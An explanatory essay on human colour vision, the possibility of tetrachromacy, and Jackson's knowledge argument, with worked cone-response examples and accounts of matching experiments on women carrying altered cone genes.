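# The knowledge argument and new colours: could an added photoreceptor give experiences that cannot be described to those who lack them?

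## How does colour vision work, and what could a fourth receptor add?

Most people see colour with three types of light-sensitive cell in the retina. Some birds, reptiles and fish use four, and some women also have four. If a person's eyes gained a working fourth type, would they see a colour they couldn't describe to anyone else? Vision science can answer part of this question, but the rest is philosophical. In his knowledge argument, Frank Jackson claimed that someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what a colour looks like.

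A quale (plural qualia) is what an experience is like for whoever has it, such as how red looks, rather than what red light does to a retina. Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or determined by the physical, and that a perfect physical duplicate of our world would therefore contain the same experiences.

### What a single cone can signal

Cones are the receptor cells that work in daylight. People with ordinary colour vision are trichromats, meaning that they have three types of cone, labelled S, M and L for short, medium and long wavelengths. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, put the absorption peaks of the three pigments at 416.9, 529.8 and 551.9 nanometres (nm). Each pigment absorbs a broad band of wavelengths around its peak, and the M and L bands overlap heavily. The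 M and L pigments are also chemically similar. In macaques, whose colour vision is much like ours, their peaks lie about 30 nm apart, and Irving (2026), in *Color Blind?*, reports that biochemists at Nagoya Institute of Technology traced almost all of that gap to three amino acids.

A cone's output can only rise or fall with the rate at which the cell absorbs light. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates it with two single-wavelength lights, one at the wavelength a receptor absorbs best and the other twice as strong at a wavelength it absorbs half as well. The receptor's output is the same for both. Because this output can't distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity, a single receptor type is colour-blind on its own.

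The visual system therefore has to determine colour by comparing signals from different cone types. If a light doubles in intensity, the L and M cones both absorb twice as much, and the ratio between them stays the same. If the wavelength changes, the ratio generally changes too. A standard way to remove the effect of intensity is to divide each cone's signal by the total, which gives the shares L/(L+M+S), M/(L+M+S) and S/(L+M+S). Since the shares add up to one, any two determine the third. Three cone types thus give two independent comparisons, and overall intensity adds a third dimension to colour vision. A dichromat, who has two cone types, gets one comparison and two dimensions. Four types could give three comparisons and four dimensions.

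*The ecological collapse of color* (2026) expresses the same counting geometrically. With intensity set aside, a trichromat's colour space is a flat region, and the most saturated colours lie along its edge, forming the familiar colour wheel. A fourth receptor type makes the space a solid, so its edge becomes a sphere of hues. This geometry describes the signals that cones can produce, but it does not show what anyone would see on the rest of the sphere.

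### A match that a fourth cone breaks

Because three numbers stand in for a whole spectrum, many different lights produce the same three. Physically different lights that look the same to a given observer are called metamers. Stockman and Rider give the example of a yellow light that matches a mixture of red and green. Televisions make yellow by mixing red and green light.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Real cones have different values, but these make the arithmetic easy. The example leaves out the S cones because they absorb almost nothing at wavelengths this long.

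| Light | L | M | A useful fourth cone | A cone that averages L and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit at 546 nm (green) | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 unit at 590 nm (yellow) | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 unit at 670 nm (red) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ unit at 546 nm plus 2½ units at 670 nm | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Half a unit of the green light gives 3 in L and 4 in M. Two and a half units of the red light add 5 in L and nothing in M. The totals are 8 and 4, the same as for one unit of pure yellow. Because the cones respond identically to the mixture and the pure yellow, no later stage of the brain can recover the difference between them.

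Suppose a fourth cone responds 7 to the pure green light, 7 to the yellow and 1 to the red. The mixture then gives 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, while the pure yellow gives 7, so the match fails. Adjusting the red and green lamps cannot restore it, because the M and L cones already determine both settings. The red light has no effect on M, so only half a unit of green will bring M to 4, and only two and a half units of red will then bring L to 8. The observer would need another lamp to match the fourth cone's response as well. Stockman and Rider define trichromacy as the ability to match test lights with a mixture of three independent primaries. A functional tetrachromat, meaning a person or animal that uses four cone types to tell apart lights that every trichromat finds identical, would need four primaries.

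A fourth cone does not always help. Suppose its response were always the average of L and M, as in the table's last column. It would give 6 to both the mixture and the pure yellow, because two lights that match in L and M must also match in their average. The same holds for any cone whose response is a fixed weighted sum of the others. It cannot separate lights that the other cones leave matched. The useful cone in the table differs from the useless one only in responding 7 instead of 6 at 590 nm, and this difference lets it distinguish the pure yellow from the mixture.

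Human fourth cones are close to the useless kind, because the extra sensitivity curve falls in a stretch of the spectrum that the M and L cones already cover. *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease* describes the known route to a fourth cone, in which a woman has two types of L cone with slightly different sensitivities. In theory, this could give her four independent channels. *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (2016) models an eye with an added cone between M and L and predicts that it would distinguish neighbouring pure wavelengths no better than a trichromat's eye. The prediction does not cover mixtures of wavelengths, which are the place to look for a gain. Pure lights vary only in wavelength and strength, and three cones already distinguish them well, but three cones can miss the difference between a pure light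 and a mixture, or between two mixtures, as in the worked example.

A fourth dimension of colour also requires a brain that can use the extra cone's signals. *A Computational Framework for Modeling* (2024) simulates the signals in the optic nerve, which mix together the form, colour and motion of a scene. A brain has to separate colour from this mixture, and it might fail to keep a fourth cone's signals apart. It is therefore useful to call a person with four cone types in the retina a four-cone carrier, whether or not their vision uses the fourth.

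If the brain merely added the fourth cone's signal to L's, the carrier would gain no fourth dimension of colour. In the toy example, the combined signal would be 13 for the green light, 15 for the yellow and 3 for the red. Half a unit of green would still match the yellow's M signal, and about 2.83 units of red would bring the combined signal up to 15. The carrier would still find a match, but with slightly more red than other people use. An unusual match alone is therefore weak evidence of a fourth dimension. Ordinary trichromats also disagree about matches because, as Stockman and Rider explain, the lens and the pigment over the central retina filter light differently from one person to the next. A carrier with a fourth dimension would find no match at any setting of the lamps.

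### Opponent channels, elementary hues and colour space

Cells downstream of the cones, in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, compute differences between cone signals. Such a stage is called an opponent channel because more of one value means less of its opposite. Two early opponent channels carry colour. One compares L with M, and the other compares S with L and M combined.

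People also experience colours in opposing pairs. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ewald Hering, relying largely on introspection, argued that red, green, blue and yellow are elementary hues and that the other hues look like blends of them. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple looks both reddish and bluish, but there is a red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. An elementary hue, which vision scientists usually call a "unique hue", is one that does not look like a blend of others. Hering also noticed that no colour looks red and green at once, or blue and yellow at once. Hermann von Helmholtz, his opponent in a long dispute, based his account on three kinds of receptor.

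Researchers can use these judgements, together with judgements about which colours resemble each other, to build a colour space, a geometrical arrangement in which more similar colours are closer together. The philosopher Fiona Macpherson's *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications* describes the classic version, which has three axes, black–white, red–green and blue–yellow, that cross at a middle grey. The colours roughly fill a sphere, or an irregular solid if they are spaced strictly by similarity. A path from red to green must pass through grey or go around it through yellow or blue, so the space has no room for a reddish green. It also has no room for a fifth elementary hue.

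The evidence is against identifying the opponent channels of the early visual system with the red–green and blue–yellow axes. Macpherson does identify them, drawing on a theory that Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson published in 1957, and calls the fit between physiology and appearance "one of the greatest successes of psychophysics". But Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, point out that the elementary hues, except red, often lie between the axes of the early channels instead of on them. Red and green are not directly opposite each other either, since a straight line between them misses the neutral point. Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, add that hue changes faster around yellow than elsewhere on the circle that the two early channels define. Two independent channels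 cannot account for that, so a later stage must transform the signals. Attempts to find the neurons responsible have mostly been inconclusive, and some researchers doubt that the four hues are special at all.

The comparisons between cones do not line up with the pairs of elementary hues, so we cannot infer the number of hues from the number of cone types. A fourth cone type would add a third comparison, but it might not add a third pair of elementary hues.

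### Why these four hues?

Belsten and colleagues (2026, *Journal of the Optical Society of America A*) propose that the four hues reflect the statistics of natural scenes. They collected 503 images of such scenes from five existing datasets, leaving out pictures with man-made objects, whose colours might already carry the biases of human colour perception. They then calculated how strongly L, M and S cones would respond to more than 225 million pixels from these images.

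They then re-described the cone responses along three uncorrelated axes. These were the sum of all the cones, S against L and M, and L against M, much as in the early visual system. The team rescaled the axes so that the colours had equal spread along each. The resulting cloud of colours had spikes, whereas colours that followed a bell curve in every direction would have formed a round cloud. Most pixels lay near grey, but strongly saturated colours were more common in particular directions than a bell curve would predict. Excess kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for a bell curve and rises as extreme values become more common, was 4.3 on the S against L and M axis and 27.0 on the L against M axis.

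The researchers then looked for an economical way to describe such a cloud, using a method called sparse coding. It builds each pixel's colour x by adding up a few fixed directions a₁, a₂ and so on, in amounts s₁, s₂ and so on that can never be negative. The method seeks the amounts, and over many pixels the directions, that make this cost as small as possible:

E = ½ ‖x − Σ aᵢsᵢ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ, with every sᵢ ≥ 0

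The first term grows with the error in the description and the second with its length; λ sets the trade-off between them. With six directions to place, the model put them at red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Replacing the four hues red, green, blue and yellow with teal, lime, orange and purple made the descriptions longer and less accurate, and rotating the original four together round the colour circle increased the combined value of the two terms.

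The calculation also produced opposition between hues, although nobody had built it in. Describing a pixel with both red and green is wasteful, so the most efficient description uses one or the other. In Optics & Photonics News' *Why Do Humans See Color in Four Hues?* (2026), Olshausen compares this to a compass, on which going north means not going south. In the same article, Belsten concludes that Helmholtz was right about the retina and Hering about experience.

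The result is impressive for so simple a model, but the number six is less of a discovery than it may appear. The researchers tried every number of directions from four to eight, and six stands out because only six directions form three clean pairs of opposites, the pattern they hoped to explain. With seven, black split into brown and a dark bluish purple; with eight, a purple joined the four hues. The directions also match human hues only in their general arrangement, since people differ a good deal over where their pure hues lie. The researchers also left out one large image collection because its statistics differed substantially from the rest. A rival account by Philipona and O'Regan also looks to the environment, but to surfaces instead of scenes. Some surfaces affect the cones in nearly the same way under changing light, and these surfaces have the elementary hues.

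If some account of this kind is right, a fourth cone would add a new elementary hue only where the world contained enough colour along the new dimension to make another direction useful. Belsten and colleagues say their method would work for any species with distinct receptors, but they ran it only for the three human cones. *The ecological collapse of color* gives some reason to doubt that there is enough colour, arguing that natural spectra never fill the larger space of hues that extra receptors make possible. But even a small signal might be enough. The difference between L and M accounts for less than a hundredth as much of the variation in natural scenes as overall brightness does, yet red is as vivid as any other hue.

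### What could change for someone with a fourth cone

A fourth type of cone might not change colour vision at all. Its response might duplicate a combination of the other cones' responses, or the brain might merge its signals with those of a neighbouring cone. The carrier would then see the same colours as everyone else and have no reason to suspect they had an extra type of cone.

The carrier might instead see finer shades of familiar hues. The pure yellow and the mixture in the worked example would look like two different yellows, one perhaps slightly more orange. Such a person would be a functional tetrachromat and would pass any test of telling lights apart. Trichromats would still have a fair idea of what the person was talking about, because they understand the description "a slightly more orange yellow". Belsten and colleagues mention a finding that makes this outcome easier to believe: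 people whose cones differ in sensitivity can agree closely on which yellow is pure, as if the hues stayed the same while the receptors varied.

Macpherson defines a novel colour as any hue beyond those that the standard theory allows people with normal vision to see in ordinary conditions, so a reddish green would qualify. Jackson's imagined case requires something stricter, an elementary hue that normal trichromats cannot see. Reddish green, if anyone could see it, could at least be described as a mixture of familiar hues, but a new elementary hue could not. It would also blend with other hues to produce more new colours, as red does to produce orange and purple.

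The most sweeping possibility is that a fourth receptor would change every colour. In a four-dimensional colour space, each colour that a trichromat sees corresponds to a range of positions along the added dimension. Yellow, grey and white would each divide into many colours, much as a single grey in a black-and-white photograph can stand for a red, a green or a blue. The new dimension would show up everywhere, including in skin, grass and paper, and no colour word that trichromats use would refer to just one colour in such a range.

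Colour matching can show whether a carrier can distinguish two lights that look identical to trichromats, but not whether the carrier sees them as two yellows or as a yellow and a colour that has no name.

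## How does the knowledge argument run, from Fred to Mary?

Jackson had long believed that no amount of physical information could capture the smell of a rose, and he thought this enough to refute physicalism. But he knew that many philosophers did not share this intuition, so in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) he looked for an argument whose premises almost anyone would accept. He began with a man who sees an extra colour. He used "physical information" to mean all the information that physics, chemistry and biology can provide, together with whatever follows from it. That includes the functional role of each brain state, meaning its causes and effects.

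### Fred and the tomatoes

Fred can tell apart any colours that other people can, and he makes one distinction that nobody else can. Given a batch of ripe tomatoes, he sorts them into two roughly equal groups. If experimenters blindfold him, shuffle the tomatoes and then ask him to sort them again, he makes the same two groups. He explains that the tomatoes come in two colours, which he calls red1 and red2. He uses "red" in both names only to match how other people talk. To him the two colours differ as much as yellow and blue do, and are not shades of a single colour. He has often tried to teach his friends the difference, without success.

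Jackson cites Fred's behaviour, testimony and physiology against a sceptic who might say that Fred sees the same red as everyone else and just has a knack for sorting tomatoes. Fred sorts the tomatoes easily in all sorts of viewing conditions, and scientists who examine him find that his visual system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum as sharply as ours separates yellow from blue. Jackson concludes that "Fred can see, really see, at least one more colour than we can", so we are to Fred as a red–green colour-blind person is to us.

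Jackson compares the sceptic to the villagers in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", in which a sighted man never manages to convince a community of blind people that he can see. They notice that he avoids ditches and wins fights, but they credit him only with a talent for doing so. Jackson thinks we would make the same mistake if we accepted that Fred can sort tomatoes but denied that he sees another colour.

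The comparison works well against someone who denies that Fred perceives anything we miss. It gives less support to the claim that he sees a new elementary hue. Fred could sort the tomatoes just as reliably if one group looked ordinary red to him and the other looked slightly more orange. His physiology does not settle this either, since an extra comparison between cones need not produce an extra elementary hue. The claim that red1 and red2 are two colours, and not two shades, therefore depends mainly on Fred's own report. Jackson can stipulate that Fred is right, but researchers who study women with four cone types, Fred's nearest real counterparts, cannot stipulate this about their subjects.

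The stipulation matters because other people could work out roughly how a slightly more orange red would look, but not how a new elementary hue would look. Jackson also leaves open whether Fred sees one new colour or two. Perhaps red1 is the red that everyone else sees, or neither of Fred's colours is.

Suppose scientists learn everything physical about Fred, including how his cones respond, whether he has an extra type, what happens in his brain and how all this leads him to sort tomatoes as he does. They would still not know what the new colour looks like. Jackson infers that physicalism leaves out something about Fred's experience.

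Jackson reinforces the point with an imagined operation. Surgeons find out how to make other people's visual systems like Fred's, or Fred leaves his body to science and they transplant his visual system into someone else. Jackson expects enormous public interest, with people saying they will at last find out what Fred had been struggling to tell them. But if the patients find something out, they cannot have known everything about Fred beforehand, even though they had all the physical information. Without this example, a physicalist could insist that complete physical knowledge already includes the look of red2. The physicalist now also has to explain why the patients seem to make a discovery.

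### Mary leaves her room

Jackson then calls Fred and his colours "essentially rhetorical devices" and makes the same point with a normal person and familiar colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to live and work in a black-and-white room, where she studies the outside world on a black-and-white screen. She specialises in the neuroscience of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then makes the lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson argues that black-and-white television must be able to teach all this, because otherwise the Open University, a British university that taught partly by broadcast, would have needed colour.

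Then someone lets Mary out, or gives her a colour television. Jackson finds it "just obvious" that seeing colours will teach her something new, both about the things around her and about what people experience when they look at them. If so, her earlier knowledge was incomplete. But she already had all the physical information, so there is more to know than the physical information. He thinks the same kind of argument would work for taste, hearing and bodily sensations.

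Mary's black-and-white room would not keep out every experience of colour, and someone who grew up in one might be unable to see colours afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the usual solution to these practical problems, in which Mary sees no colours from birth and a medical procedure later gives her normal vision. Half of this version has a real precedent in the psychologist Knut Nordby, a colour vision specialist who saw no colours. This version also makes Mary much more like Fred's neighbours, who also need an operation.

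### The argument in steps

Most discussions use Mary's case, and the argument then runs as follows.

1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about other people's colour vision.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns something about their colour vision.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So some facts about other people's colour vision are not physical facts.

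If physicalism is true, someone who knows every physical fact knows every fact. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, supports this claim by imagining a world with the same physical facts as ours and no other facts. Someone who knew every physical fact there would know everything. If the same knowledge leaves something out in our world, our world must contain further facts. These facts cannot be physical, because the two worlds have the same physical facts.

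Jackson wrote the 1986 paper to answer the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had reconstructed the argument as follows: Mary knows everything about brain states but does not know everything about sensations, so sensations are not brain states. Churchland objected that "knows" changes meaning between the two premises, from knowledge by description to knowledge by acquaintance. Jackson agreed that this was a bad argument but denied that it was his. He had claimed that Mary knows everything physical, not that she knows everything about brain states. If qualia are properties of brain states, as he thought they might be, then there is something about brain states that she does not know.

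Jackson also denies that the argument depends on what Mary can imagine. Perhaps she could imagine red before seeing it, but he claims that she would not know what seeing red is like. If physicalism were true, she would already know and would not need to imagine it. He also rejects the explanation that she merely failed to notice what followed from her knowledge, as people sometimes do, which would not threaten physicalism. He finds it very hard to believe that Mary, on seeing a tomato, would say she could have worked out what seeing red is like with a little more logic. He offers no proof that she could not have, and physicalists who think that complete knowledge would be enough disagree with him.

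The most important clarification is that Mary learns about other people's experiences as well as her own. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience of red, because she had never had one. A physicalist can agree that she gains a new experience, along with new brain states, and then knows about them. The difficulty for the physicalist is that other people's experiences had a feature that was conspicuous to them but hidden from her throughout the years she studied them. In the same way, the patients who receive Fred's visual system learn something about what Fred saw when he first sorted the tomatoes.

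Seeing a colour for the first time is not enough to learn what other people experience. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates these two steps with the story of Marianna, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Marianna leaves a black-and-white environment for rooms that hold abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but nothing whose usual colour would tell her which colour is which. She sees a red, a green, a blue and a yellow slide and wonders which of them matches the way a clear sky looks to other people. She has now seen blue, but she does not know that it is the colour other people see in the sky, and she might guess red. She finds out only when she sees the sky herself, and even then she must assume that her visual system works as theirs does. This assumption is modest for Marianna but larger for Fred's patients, who must trust that the surgeons copied everything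 that affects how the colour looks.

Churchland also objects that the argument proves too much. Suppose that a dualist, someone who holds that experience has non-physical properties, lectures Mary about qualia over her black-and-white television. She would still seem to learn something when she gets out, so if her surprise refutes physicalism, it should refute dualism too. Jackson replies that such lectures could tell her some things about qualia, such as that the look of yellow is nearly as different from the look of blue as white is from black, but that there is no reason to expect them to tell her everything. He says physics and neuroscience are different because nobody needs a colour television to learn them.

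This is a fair answer so long as lectures can convey every physical fact. But the objection shows that no lecture on any subject would give Mary what she lacks, so her ignorance may have more to do with the limits of lectures than with the limits of the physical world. To rule that out, Jackson needs to assume that every physical fact can be learned from a description.

### Looking is enough for Mary

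In Jackson's original story, Mary has normal eyes and a normal brain and lacks only exposure to colour, so she can learn what red looks like by seeing a tomato. The rest of us cannot learn about Fred's colours in the same way. We have been looking at red1 and red2 tomatoes all our lives, but the two reds are metamers for us, so more looking will not help. We would need an operation like the one Jackson imagines.

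Mary's case is also easier for readers to judge. Those with normal colour vision already know what red looks like, so they can compare it with a neuroscientific description and feel that the description leaves it out. They can't make that comparison for Fred's red2, and have to take his word that there is a further colour at all. Mary's case needs one fewer assumption, since nobody doubts that people see red.

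Fred's case has a different advantage. Nobody can fill in what we don't know about his experience, so his case gives a more accurate picture of what it would be like to have only the physical facts. Mary can seem like a well-read person with an odd gap in her education, which the rest of us could fill in for her. Neither case lets anyone test the claim directly, because no reader has complete physical knowledge of colour vision. The verdict in both cases is a guess about how a finished science would compare with the unfinished one we have.

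The cases also differ in language. Mary learns the word "red" from people who have seen red things, and she can correctly call tomatoes and fire engines red before she has seen one in colour. Fred has to invent his words, and he may be the only person who can apply them by sight. Jackson allows that Fred might have had some success in teaching the words to his children, who could have inherited his eyes.

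### The archangel and the bat

The philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar argument before Jackson. In 1925 he imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could also perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel would know exactly how ammonia is built and what it does to the membranes and nerves of the human nose. But Broad held that it could not predict the smell of ammonia unless it had smelled some or someone had told it. A physicalist can reply that the archangel would know the smell, and neither side then has anything to add. Fred's operation and Mary's release both break this deadlock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* credits Mary's case with doing so because, once she leaves the room, the physicalist must explain why she seems to learn something.

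In 1950, B. A. Farrell described a case closer to Fred's, in which a Martian has senses that humans lack, so humans do not know what its experience is like. Farrell did not think this was a problem for physicalism.

The best-known forerunner is Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by sonar, and Nagel argued that we could know every objective fact about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to perceive with it. Creatures with many different kinds of senses can grasp objective facts, whereas the bat's experience can be understood only from the bat's point of view. Nagel thought that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

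Jackson distinguished his argument from this one. His concerned a property of Fred's experience, which other people could come to know while remaining themselves. He was not complaining that physical information fails to tell us what it is like to be Fred. Fred knows, for instance, that he himself is the one seeing the new colour. Nobody else can have that knowledge, because nobody else is Fred, and dualists can't supply it any more than physicalists can.

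Jackson also thought that Nagel made too much of the difficulty of imagining an unfamiliar experience. David Hume had suggested that someone who knew the neighbouring shades of blue could work out a missing one, but on Nagel's account bats are too unlike us for us to work out their experiences this way. Jackson replied that physicalism implies nothing about the powers of human imagination. If physicalism were true, he argued, enough physical information about Fred would make it unnecessary to imagine his experience or work it out from our own.

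### Experiences that cause nothing

Jackson's 1982 paper takes its title from epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces qualia but that qualia have no effect on anything physical. He defends this view against the common objection that qualia could not then have evolved, since they would do nothing to help an animal survive. He replies that a polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a warm coat has to be heavy, and the warmth helps the bear more than the weight harms it. Qualia could likewise be by-products of useful brain processes.

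It is harder to see how behaviour could be evidence of qualia that do not cause it. Jackson answers with an analogy. If *The Times* reports that Spurs won a football match, then *The Telegraph* has almost certainly reported it too, although neither paper copies the other. We infer the match from the first report, and the second report from the match. In the same way, we can infer what is happening in people's brains from what they do, and their qualia from what is happening in their brains.

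Jackson admits that this chain is shakier than the one about newspapers, but he says that everyone faces the problem of other minds. That reply is reasonable for ordinary colours, because a person who sees red can assume that a similar brain state in someone else comes with a similar experience. Nobody else has Fred's new brain states, so nobody else can check in their own case which quale goes with them, or whether any does. On Jackson's account, even Fred's statement that red1 and red2 look utterly different is caused by his brain and not by how they look. The claim that he sees two colours and not two shades rests mainly on his word, so epiphenomenalism weakens the main evidence for it. A dualist who let qualia affect the brain would avoid this difficulty, but would have to accept non-physical causes in the physical world.

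### What do people say about Mary?

Jackson wanted premises that as many people as possible would find obvious. Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), in *Who knows what Mary knew?*, put a version of the case to members of the general US population, and 82.1% of those who responded said that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. This answer was common across demographic groups, so it isn't peculiar to philosophers. But most physicalist philosophers would give it too, and it leaves open whether Mary learns a fact when she sees red and whether any such fact is non-physical.

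Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, investigated why the case is so compelling. Participants read that Mary sees a red rose for the first time, then rated from 1 to 7 how transformative this was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. In one experiment, which analysed data from 25 people, participants also read about Jack, an expert billiards player who takes a physics course and learns the laws that govern his shots. They rated Mary's experience as transformative, but not Jack's new knowledge. They also thought Mary's first sight of red was more likely to show up in her brain than her earlier expertise.

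A second experiment, with 57 people, replaced Jack with Susan, a painter of roses who learns the science of colour, and the results were similar. In a third, 29 people compared a rose that Mary consciously sees with one that flashes past too quickly for her to notice. They judged that consciously seeing the rose was more transformative and more likely to register in the brain.

In *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, Berent (2024) reasoned that if people were responding to something non-physical in Mary's experience, they should think it less likely to show up in the brain. They thought it more likely to, and the more bodily the experience seemed to them, the more transformative they tended to find it. Berent concludes that such intuitions come from psychological biases and are a poor guide to what consciousness is.

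The results do not count against Jackson that directly. He says that Mary's brain will change when she sees red, and someone who thinks the brain produces qualia should expect a new quale to come with a new brain state. The participants also rated how transformative the experience was, and a first parachute jump might be transformative without teaching anyone a new fact. Still, the experiments show that people can find Mary's first sight of red momentous without thinking of it as separate from her body. An opponent of physicalism therefore can't treat the strength of people's reaction as support for non-physical facts.

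### Which steps can a physicalist deny?

Jackson claimed that his argument was valid and that its premises were highly plausible, though he admitted that he could not demonstrate them. A physicalist who accepts that the argument is valid has to reject at least one of its several premises.

One could deny that Mary has all the physical facts, since perhaps some of them can't be learned from books and lectures. Or one could deny that she learns anything, on the grounds that someone with complete physical knowledge would already know what red looks like. Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s and became a physicalist.

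Many physicalists accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is knowledge of a fact. She might gain an ability, such as imagining and recognising red, or become acquainted with red, as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city. Others accept that she gains factual knowledge, but of a fact she already knew and now grasps through a new concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalists choose this last reply. It often goes with the view that physical facts can fix the facts about experience even if nobody could deduce one from the other, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to the discovery that water is H₂O.

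All these replies also apply to the people who receive Fred's visual system. But in Fred's case, a physicalist can also object earlier in the argument, by claiming that an extra receptor would show him only finer shades of red, not a new colour.

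## Do human tetrachromats see hues that others cannot?

Fred's nearest real counterparts are women who carry a gene for mild colour blindness. About 6% of men have three types of cone, one of which is most sensitive to a different wavelength than usual. In 5% of men the M cones peak closer to the L cones, and in 1% of men the L cones peak closer to the M cones. These men still have three cone signals to compare, but two are so alike that some reds and greens are hard to tell apart. In 1948 the Dutch physicist Hessel de Vries realised that the daughters of such men should have four cone types, because they would inherit the altered cone from their fathers and the usual three from their mothers. According to the magazine Discover, he speculated on the last page of his paper that these women might distinguish more colours than other people, but he never wrote about them again.

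### Having a fourth cone and using it

The genes for the M and L pigments are on the X chromosome, of which women have two. Early in development, each cell of a female embryo switches off one of the two at random, and its descendants keep the same one switched off. A carrier's retina therefore becomes a patchwork of cones that use her father's genes and cones that use her mother's. Jordan, Deeb and colleagues estimate that about 12% of women have four cone types for this reason (*The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, 2010).

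The retina may need no special wiring to pass on the extra signal. Near its centre, many of the cells that send colour signals to the brain compare one cone with a pool of its neighbours. If that cone is of the fourth type, the comparison carries information about that type. The brain would then have to sort its inputs by cone type, perhaps by grouping those that rise and fall together. Jordan and colleagues think this is possible because in most species of South American monkey, two-thirds of the females gain a third dimension of colour from an extra pigment gene. But they also cite a computer model by Wachtler and colleagues in which natural scenes held too little information for a brain to learn to separate a fourth cone type unaided.

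Without that separation, the fourth signal would merge with another. Konstantakopoulou, Rodriguez-Carmona and Barbur (2012), in *Processing of color*, found signs of such merging. At lower light levels, carriers of an altered L cone needed 28% less colour signal than men with ordinary vision. The researchers suggest that signals from the altered cones pool with those from the M cones, the nearest normal type, and that the pooled signal more strongly suppresses the rods, the receptors used at night. A carrier could therefore have unusually good colour vision in dim light without an extra dimension of colour.

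In *A Study of Women Heterozygous for Colour Deficiencies* (1993), Jordan and Mollon use the term "weak tetrachromacy" for having four cone types but only three channels to carry their signals. A weak tetrachromat accepts trichromatic colour matches, but her matches can fail when the background changes colour. A coloured background reduces the sensitivity of the cone types that share a channel by different amounts, which changes how much each contributes to the merged signal. In 1981 Nagy and colleagues reported four probable carriers of colour deficiency whose matches changed in this way. Functional tetrachromacy requires what Jordan and Mollon call the strong form, in which four independent signals reach the cortex.

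### Eight women who refused a match

Jordan and Mollon tested 43 women and confirmed, by examining their sons, that 31 of the women carried some form of colour deficiency. The most promising candidates for tetrachromacy were 14 women whose sons had a mildly altered cone, the M cone in seven cases and the L cone in the other seven.

In one test, each woman watched a large field that alternated every two seconds between pure 590 nm light, which looks yellow or orange, and a mixture of red and green light. She used a joystick to make the two look the same. A trichromat can always do this, as the worked example with invented cones showed. Eight of the 14 women said they could not get a satisfactory match, and no woman from any other group said so. The eight described a difference in hue, and two called the mixture "the wrong kind of orange". They did not describe a blotchy field, as they might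 have if different parts of the retina disagreed about the match.

A woman might reject a match only because her standards are strict, so Jordan and Mollon added a test in which a tetrachromat would find fewer matches than other people. One field contained a mixture of 546 and 600 nm light, and the other a mixture of 570 and 690 nm light. S cones hardly respond to any of these wavelengths, so for most people the colours of the lights, at a fixed brightness, lie along a single line from green to red. Changing the proportions of each mixture moves its colour along part of this line, and the two mixtures match wherever those parts overlap, so an ordinary observer can find many matches. A woman with three useful cone types in this part of the spectrum would have a plane of colours instead of a line. Each mixture would trace its own path across the plane, and the paths would cross at no more than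 one point, so she would find at most one match.

All seven carriers of an altered L cone, and most carriers of an altered M cone, accepted about as wide a range of matches as anyone else. One woman, cDA7, kept returning to a single match, but she had not refused to match the lights in the earlier test. Another woman, who had refused, also set her matches close together, but she completed only three of the seven matches. So the two tests mostly picked out different women.

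The match that cDA7 chose was also odd because it lay well away from those that other people accepted. If she had ordinary colour vision plus an extra dimension, they should have accepted her match, just as a colour-blind man accepts the matches of someone with normal vision. Jordan and Mollon concluded that if she was a tetrachromat, her vision could not simply be normal colour vision with something added.

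### cDa29

For the 2010 study, Jordan and colleagues recruited colour-deficient children through a television feature and a local school, then invited their mothers. They tested 24 carriers of an altered M cone, seven carriers of an altered L cone and 22 people with no known deficiency. Only one woman, a carrier of an altered M cone whom the researchers called cDa29, rejected every match on a clinical matching instrument.

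Their main test required participants to pick out a mixture of lights, rather than judge whether two lights matched. On each trial, the participant saw three 150-millisecond flashes, two of pure 590 nm light and one of 670 nm red mixed with 546 nm green, and had to say which was the mixture. A computer presented each of the 90 combinations of ten red-to-green ratios and nine brightnesses of the pure light three times. Headphones played white noise to mask the sound of the shutters, and flickering coloured noise hid the edges of the field. Of the 24 carriers of an altered M cone, 18 took this test.

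A trichromat should fail near the ratio and brightness at which the two lights match, and almost everyone made errors and took longer to answer there. cDa29 made no errors and did not slow down at any ratio. She answered faster than the other participants, on average 1.221 seconds after the first flash began, and was just as accurate two months later. The researchers considered whether a coarse patchwork of cones might be helping her, with ordinary patches revealing the mixture at some ratios and altered patches at others. In that case the field should have looked patchy, but she said it did not.

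The last test used 15 painted discs. The researchers had mixed two sets of paints, each from its own pair of pigments, so that some discs from one set looked almost the same as discs from the other to people with ordinary cones but not to people with an altered M cone. Participants rated how different each pair of discs looked, and a computer turned the ratings into a map with similar discs close together. cDa29 and her two colour-deficient sons separated the two sets, but none of the 16 people with ordinary vision did.

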